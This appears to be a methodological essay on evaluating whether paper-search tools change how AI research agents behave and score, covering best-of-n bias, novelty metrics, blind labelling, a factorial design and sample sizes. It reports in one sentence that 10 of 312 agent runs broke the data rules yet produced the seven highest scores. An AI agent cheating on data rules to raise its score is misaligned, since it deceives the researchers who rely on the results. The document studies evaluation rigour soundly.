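Reporting the best of several runs makes comparisons worse. An agent with a 30% chance of a medal in each run has a 66% chance of winning at least one in three runs. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes one of the harnesses that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, gives the average medal rate over three runs with a standard error. It separately lists the 54 of 75 contests in which at least one run won a medal, and calls this result descriptive.

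The flight-delay runs show how large this distortion can be. Taking the best of three rule-abiding attempts, chosen on data the agent could see, raised the typical score by 0.0081. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091. Comparing the best of three runs with a search tool to a single run without it could therefore show a gain nearly as large as a model upgrade, even if the tool had no effect. Cheating also distorts the maximum score most. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, but they produced the seven highest scores.

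### Counting what an agent tries

At least five quantities help to show whether search changes an agent's behaviour.

The share of code changes is the simplest. It should include rejected proposals as well as accepted ones.

The number of distinct mechanisms is closer to what people mean by new ideas, but it rises with the number of experiments. If reading papers takes time, an agent with search will run fewer experiments and may try fewer mechanisms for that reason alone. A fair comparison would count mechanisms over the same number of experiments, and separately over the same amount of time.

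Distance from the current best measures how far each proposal departs from the program it builds on. Counting edited lines is a poor way to measure this because a small edit can change a program substantially. For example, the feed-forward layer that transformed Safdar and Saadeldin's network needed a change to only one setting. *FML-bench* compares numerical representations of whole programs, but these can also mislead. In an early check, Brilliantov and colleagues found that such representations grouped unrelated techniques because those techniques often appear near each other in code.

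They therefore had a language model describe each technique in about 40 tokens, covering what it computes but not the subject of the contest or the exact settings. They grouped similar descriptions, had the model review the groups, and then relabelled all the runs with the agreed names. This is probably the most careful method available, but the labelling model, GLM 5.2, had also written many of the solutions, so it might describe its own techniques in finer detail than those of another model.

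To measure retreat after failure, one can compare how often an agent proposes something bold after a bold success and after a bold failure:

retreat = share of bold proposals after a bold success − share after a bold failure

Failures become more common late in a run, so the comparison should use experiments from the same stage. Safdar and Saadeldin based their account of their agent's retreats on reading its log. A number like this would let researchers compare agents.

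The remaining measure is whether a retrieved idea also appears in runs without search. The answer depends heavily on the number of offline runs. If an agent thinks of an idea unaided in 10% of runs, the chance that it appears at least once in eight offline runs is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

It is better to compare how often the idea appears per run with search and without.

These measures all depend on someone's judgement of what is bold, new or the same. A labeller who knows that an agent had access to papers may be quicker to call its changes new. Blind labelling reduces this bias. For an analysis of design programs, Cole and colleagues fixed the categories first and hid the model, the score and the hypothesis from the automatic labellers. The researchers agreed with 33 of the 36 labels they checked.

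Blinding is harder when the log shows the searches. To compare runs with and without papers, a labeller should see only the program before and after each change, in shuffled order and with citations and comments removed. A second labeller should repeat a sample. When Cole and colleagues ran this kind of check on other judgements about agents' logs, two models agreed on 82% to 91% of items. That is enough agreement to detect large differences in behaviour but not small ones.

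### An experiment with eight conditions

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent got papers, permission to edit code and new instructions at almost the same time, so one run can't show which of them mattered. Crossing the three would separate them:

| Condition | Can read papers | May edit code | Told to try new mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |
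| 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The average effect of papers on the final score is the mean score of the four conditions with papers minus the mean score of the four without. Permission and the instruction are equally common in both groups, so their effects cancel out. We can use the same runs to measure the effects of permission and of the instruction.

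The share of code changes needs a different comparison because it is zero by definition in the four conditions that prohibit code changes. That leaves conditions 3, 5, 7 and 8. If papers raise the share from condition 3 to condition 5, they move agents towards mechanisms without any prompting. If papers raise it only from 7 to 8, they help agents carry out an instruction they already had. If the share is about the same in 3 and 5 but much higher in both 7 and 8, the instruction caused the increase.

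Safdar and Saadeldin's citation rule has to apply in all eight conditions, so agents that can't read papers will have to cite from memory. The researchers should also record how much each agent uses the tool, because an agent told to be novel may read more papers than one that isn't.

### Why to count runs and not experiments

A run of 100 experiments is not 100 independent observations. Each experiment builds on the last, and an early choice can shape everything that follows. If m is the number of experiments in a run and ρ is the correlation between experiments in the same run, the variance of the run's average is larger than for independent experiments by a factor of

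1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 experiments and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 10.9, so the run carries about as much information as nine independent experiments.

Suppose one run has access to papers, another doesn't, and the run with papers tries more new mechanisms. If papers had no effect, this would still happen half the time by chance, however many experiments each run contained. With three runs of each kind, the chance that every run with papers tries more new mechanisms than every run without them is 1 / C(6, 3) = 1/20. With four of each, it is 1/70. The tiny probability for Safdar and Saadeldin's jump in code changes therefore can't establish that papers would change what other runs try.

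For the average effect of papers in the eight-condition design, the number of runs per condition is about

n = 3.9 × (σ / δ)²

Detecting an effect the size of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's model upgrade, with the same spread between runs, would take six runs in each of eight conditions, or 48 in all. Comparing just two conditions would take about 44 runs and answer only one question. Testing whether papers help more when the agent is allowed to edit code takes about four times as many runs to detect a difference of the same size.

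Forty-eight overnight runs of autoresearch, with 100 five-minute experiments each, would take about 400 hours on one graphics processor. Safdar and Saadeldin's whole programme took 2,400 hours. The calculation assumes that autoresearch results vary between runs about as much, relative to the effect, as results on the flight-delay task did, which nobody has established. Agents also already know a lot about ordinary language models, the subject of autoresearch, so the experiment should include at least one unfamiliar problem. If search helps on some tasks and not on others, running the same task a hundred times will give a precise answer only for that task.

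### Equal budgets, wording and timing

Conditions should have equal budgets, but the winner can depend on whether the budget is measured in time or tokens. On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra by 54.6% to 44.2% at the full time limit, while Astra scores higher at every token count its runs reach. A search tool uses up both, because reading takes time away from experiments and every page adds tokens.

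More thinking can also reduce the number of attempts an agent makes in a fixed time. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran the harness MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash on ten contests for 24 hours, the highest reasoning setting produced 18.5 attempts per run and no medals, while the medium setting produced 62.8 attempts per run and medals in 25% of runs. A study of search should therefore fix the time limit, report the tokens used, and ideally include a control in which the agent reflects just as much but sees no web pages.

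Dollar cost is a poor measure of an agent's effort. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job with the same model cost $0.08 through one agent and $1.86 through another, mostly because the provider had cached different amounts of the input.

The prompts must match as well. A tool usually comes with a few lines of instructions, which may also suggest a strategy. In their follow-up, Cole and colleagues addressed this by asking the agents without web access to review earlier work too.

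Brilliantov and colleagues' tests of a tool for finding pretrained models show why the agents being compared should differ only in the tool. On 14 contests, they added the tool together with encouragement to delegate work and strict rules for validation. These changes raised the average percentile by 4.3 points (interval −1.0 to 9.2), but the tool's effect can't be separated from that of the other changes. In shorter sessions on 29 contests, they added only the tool and its usage notes. The gain was 1.9 points with GLM 5.2 (just above zero to 3.9) and 0.4 points with an early version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (−2.2 to 2.9). The GLM result is weak evidence that the tool helps, because it barely reached significance and was one of several comparisons.

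Finally, the conditions should run at the same time and in random order, because companies can change the software behind a hosted model without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every pairing of agent and model, which kept differences between machines out of the comparison.
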